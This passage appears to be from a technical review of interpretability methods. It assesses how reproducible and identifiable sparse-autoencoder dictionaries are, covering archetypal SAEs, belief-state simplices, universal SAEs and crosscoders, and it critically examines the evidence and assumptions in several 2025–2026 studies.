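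On DINOv2, an image model, matched directions from separate runs of the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Both methods explained about 89% of the variance. However, the two most similar directions within the relaxed version's dictionary had a similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK, so the constraint doesn't bring the dictionary closer to the conditions for unique codes.

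Fel and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries from two runs on the same data differ by at most 2√m times the size of the whole data matrix, where m is the number of directions. Any two dictionaries in the convex hull satisfy this stability bound, so it gives no reason to expect the runs to agree.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the agreement. Training starts with each direction equal to one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so all runs begin with the same dictionary. They also started an ordinary TopK SAE this way. The table shows the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between matched directions in two runs.

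| SAE | DINOv2: distance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, random start | 0.43 | 0.20 | 94% |
| Archetypal | 0.24 | 0.17 | 76% |
| TopK, started at cluster centres | 0.07 | 0.11 | 91% |

The shared starting weights alone produced more agreement between runs than the full archetypal method. When Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal SAEs from different random weights, the distance between runs on Pythia, by a slightly looser measure, fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. It fell to 0.17 for TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

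They also point out that cosine similarity is misleading when the activations have a large average vector, because directions near that average look alike whatever they represent. Subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity between Pythia's cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

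These tests covered one class of images and one layer of a small language model, without a search over settings, so the constraint may still help elsewhere. But starting runs from the same point makes their features reproducible much as fixing the random seed does, so this reproducibility doesn't show that the data allow only one dictionary.

A test with known factors gives the archetypal method better support. Fel and colleagues combined four objects at a time, from sets of 9 to 20, into single images and checked whether some feature indicated each object's presence. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so TopK did little better than that. However, each dictionary had exactly as many features as there were objects, and nobody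 knows the right number for real activations.

### Simplex shapes inside activations

Simplices may also arise in networks trained without a simplex constraint. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates a text, so that each token depends on a changing hidden state. To predict the next token well, a network has to estimate the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far. These probabilities, called a belief state, are nonnegative and sum to one. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sequences and found that a linear map recovers the belief state from the activations.

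*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) repeated the test on more realistic text. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight SAE directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and computed the ideal belief state, using full knowledge of how Gemma had generated the text.

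A linear regression on the small transformer's activations explained 49% of the variance in the ideal belief state. It explained 41% for a transformer trained on text in which the active direction could change to any of the others, so most of the score came from recognising the active direction by its effect on the words, not from learning the ring. The small transformer's activations still reflected the ring to some degree, because the average activations for the eight directions fitted a circle better in the true order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

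Jerpelea knew the belief state in advance. Someone who had to find the simplex from activations alone could get the wrong corners, because beliefs may never reach certainty. Suppose there are three hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes to one of the other two at random. Each state has its own token, which is twice as likely in that state as in either of the others. Even an endless run of the first token raises the belief in the first state only to about 90%, because the state might just have changed. The beliefs stay inside a smaller triangle with corners such as (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), so volume minimisation would return corners that are blends of states.

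Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden variables. Levinson grouped similar SAE directions, fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations, and kept 13 groups that fitted well with three or four corners. Features that respond to different contexts can also produce a good fit by filling a triangle between them, so Levinson tested whether positions in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature did.

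Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners, in the interior or in both, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. In one of the five, the corners seem to correspond to grammatical person. Pushing activations towards a chosen corner of this simplex changed the text as intended 42% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the success rate for the random groups was as high as 36%.

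The prediction test is also biased towards the simplex. A position in a triangle consists of two free numbers, and two informative features can easily predict more than a single feature can, whether or not they form a mixture. Comparing the simplex with the best pair of features would be fairer. Levinson acknowledges that the clearest success, a group of 26 features, may combine several distinctions rather than track one hidden variable.

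In vision models, attention gives another reason to expect simplices. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from patches of the image, with positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) therefore proposes that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, such as a mixture of animal types plus a mixture of positions in the image. In DINOv2, mixtures of only about ten extreme points per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as an SAE did. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The comparison also favors the mixtures, because they use new points for each image, while an SAE has to use one dictionary for all images.

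The paper proves that activations from one layer generally don't determine the separate mixtures. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of a triangle and the same triangle upside down, so its points could come from two mixtures with three corners each. It is also the sum of three line segments, so the same points could come from three factors that each vary between two extremes. The paper suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between such descriptions. How often each activation occurs might also help, since the proof uses only which activations are possible.

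*How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes language model activations as sums of points from nearly perpendicular curves and surfaces. Only some of these are straight rays, the shape of an SAE's features.

### One dictionary for several layers or models

A second view can help determine a code. Suppose the same code z produces the activations D⁽¹⁾z in one model and D⁽²⁾z in another. If we stack the two activations, the Kruskal rank of the combined dictionary is at least as high as that of either part. For example, the "sidewalktree" direction may lie in the plane of "tree" and "sidewalk" in the first model but not in the second. The three stacked directions are then linearly independent, so the code is unique. But if the second activation is a linear function of the first, every linear dependence among the first model's directions also holds in the second, and stacking doesn't raise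 the Kruskal rank above that of the first dictionary.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier (ViT). Each model has its own encoder and its own set of decoder directions, but feature number 500, say, is meant to have the same meaning in all three. At each step, training picks one model i at random, computes the code z⁽ⁱ⁾ from its activation, and uses that code to rebuild the activations of all three models. The loss is

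‖h⁽¹⁾ − D⁽¹⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + ‖h⁽²⁾ − D⁽²⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + ‖h⁽³⁾ − D⁽³⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾‖.

This rewards shared features, because information private to one model can't help rebuild the others. However, no term requires the three encoders to give the same code for the same image.

Thasarathan and colleagues use two measures of how much a feature is shared across three models. One is firing entropy, which is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features scored close to 1. But a feature that responds to dogs in one model, cars in another and boats in the third would also score 1 if those objects were equally common.

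Co-firing is better evidence because it measures how often a feature is active in all three models on the same input. For the hundred or so features that contribute most to reconstruction, 50–80% of activations were joint. The overall share was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each model. Between 23% and 38% of the shared dictionary's features matched an ordinary SAE feature with a similarity above 0.5. They suggest the low overlap means joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. They may be right, but two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also learn many different features, and a fair comparison would subtract that difference.

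Crosscoders use a similar idea. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list them as a tool for features that span several layers, and other researchers have used them to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder usually computes one code from all the views together and rebuilds each view with its own decoder. For two views, the standard loss adds to the squared errors a penalty of

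λ z_j (‖d_j⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖d_j⁽²⁾‖)

for every feature j. If d_j⁽²⁾ is close to zero, the analyst labels the feature private to the first view.

The penalty can make this label wrong in two ways. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the first view and one of length 0.1 to the second, and let λ = 0.2. The best length v for the second decoder contribution minimises (0.1 − v)² + 0.2v, which gives v = 0. The crosscoder therefore labels the feature private to the first view, even though it is present in both.

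A crosscoder can also replace one shared feature with two private ones. If the shared feature contributes a vector of length 1 to each view, the best decoder lengths are 0.9 each, and the penalty is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.36. Two private features with decoder lengths of 0.9 have the same penalty and reconstruction error, so the loss doesn't favour the shared description. A limit on the number of active features would favour it, because it uses one feature instead of two.

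Such a limit, which universal SAEs have, can also make shared features look private. If a feature is weak in one model, that model's encoder may drop it in favour of stronger ones. Thasarathan and colleagues found features for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes that were active only in DINOv2. One could test whether these features are private by training a linear readout to predict them from the other two models' activations. If it succeeds, those models also contain the information, so the features are not private to DINOv2.

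### Do the theorems' assumptions hold?

Few papers check these assumptions directly, so the answers below are mostly inferences from the definitions. The exceptions name their source.

The three-view theorem requires the views to be independent given the factors. Layers of one network violate this condition because each layer computes its activations from earlier ones. If the first layer retains some background texture as well as the factors, the next can carry it forward, and the two layers are then dependent even given the factors.

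Separate models that receive the same photograph have a similar problem, since its lighting and noise affect them all. Showing each model a different photograph of the same scene is better than counting every property of a shared photograph as a factor. Counting every property would make the views independent, because each activation is a fixed function of the photograph, but it would create as many categories as there are distinct photographs. With rendered scenes, whose factors are known, an analyst can test independence by holding the factors fixed and checking whether the models' activations still vary together.

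Models trained on shared data in which trees and sidewalks appear together may all learn the same blend of the two. Sharing training data doesn't break conditional independence, though, because a trained model is a fixed function.

The assumption of channel-wise distortion holds for many hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of a transformer, but fails in most other places. These neurons apply one fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs, which is exactly the form g(As). Since g is known, there is no unknown distortion to remove. But g may also not be invertible, because ReLU, a common choice, turns every negative input into zero. The assumption fails over a whole layer because attention and normalisation combine channels nonlinearly.

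The weights in a belief state or a single attention head sum to one by definition. However, the head's weights apply to vectors that change with every input, whereas volume minimisation assumes that the simplex's corners are fixed. Ordinary SAE codes have no fixed sum, and dividing each activation vector by the sum of its entries wouldn't help, because dictionary directions have negative entries.

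If the corners are linearly independent and the weights on them sum to one, some weighted sum of the channels equals 1 for every sample. An analyst can test part of the assumption by looking for such a sum, and can rule the model out if none exists. Finding one is only weak evidence for the model, because a constant offset in the activations can have the same effect.

In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) design the network so that the assumption holds. They replace a layer's output with the closest mixture of learned corners and pass only that mixture to the next layer. Their lemma shows that, for a given set of corners, the mixture weights are unique if the corners are linearly independent. It doesn't show that another network would learn the same corners.

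Whether samples reach the faces of the simplex depends on the kind of factor. Sparse features are zero on most inputs, so they easily provide the zeros that the sufficiently scattered condition needs, but they usually lack a fixed sum. Belief states have a fixed sum but may never contain a zero, as in the example with three hidden states. Attention weights are also positive wherever attention is allowed, although many are nearly zero. As with hyperspectral images, checking the fitted weights can't show whether the samples reach the faces.

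Researchers don't know the number of factors and can't infer it from the rank of the data, because they expect far more features than dimensions. The theory of Peng and colleagues partly solves this problem, since under it small dictionaries can recover the most frequent features. But this requires a suitable limit on active features and data in which any two unrelated features sometimes occur apart.

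Having more factors than dimensions is the hardest problem for the simplex and CCA theorems, which need linearly independent columns. For example, the centre of a square is an even mixture of either pair of opposite corners, so knowing all four corners isn't enough to determine the weights.

The three-view theorem allows more factors than dimensions, but too few for network features. If three models each have 768-dimensional activations, their Kruskal ranks sum to at most 2,304, so the theorem covers at most 1,151 factors. Meeting the version of the condition for more than three views would require at least 11 such models for 4,096 factors, and the views would still have to be independent given the factors. Sparse dictionary theory handles thousands of factors more naturally, but it depends on sparsity rather than on a simplex or multiple views.

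A small group of features can avoid the problem, since three corners fit in 768 dimensions. But the analyst first has to separate the group from everything else in the activation. Levinson does this with SAE directions, so if those directions are blends, the simplex may be a blend too.
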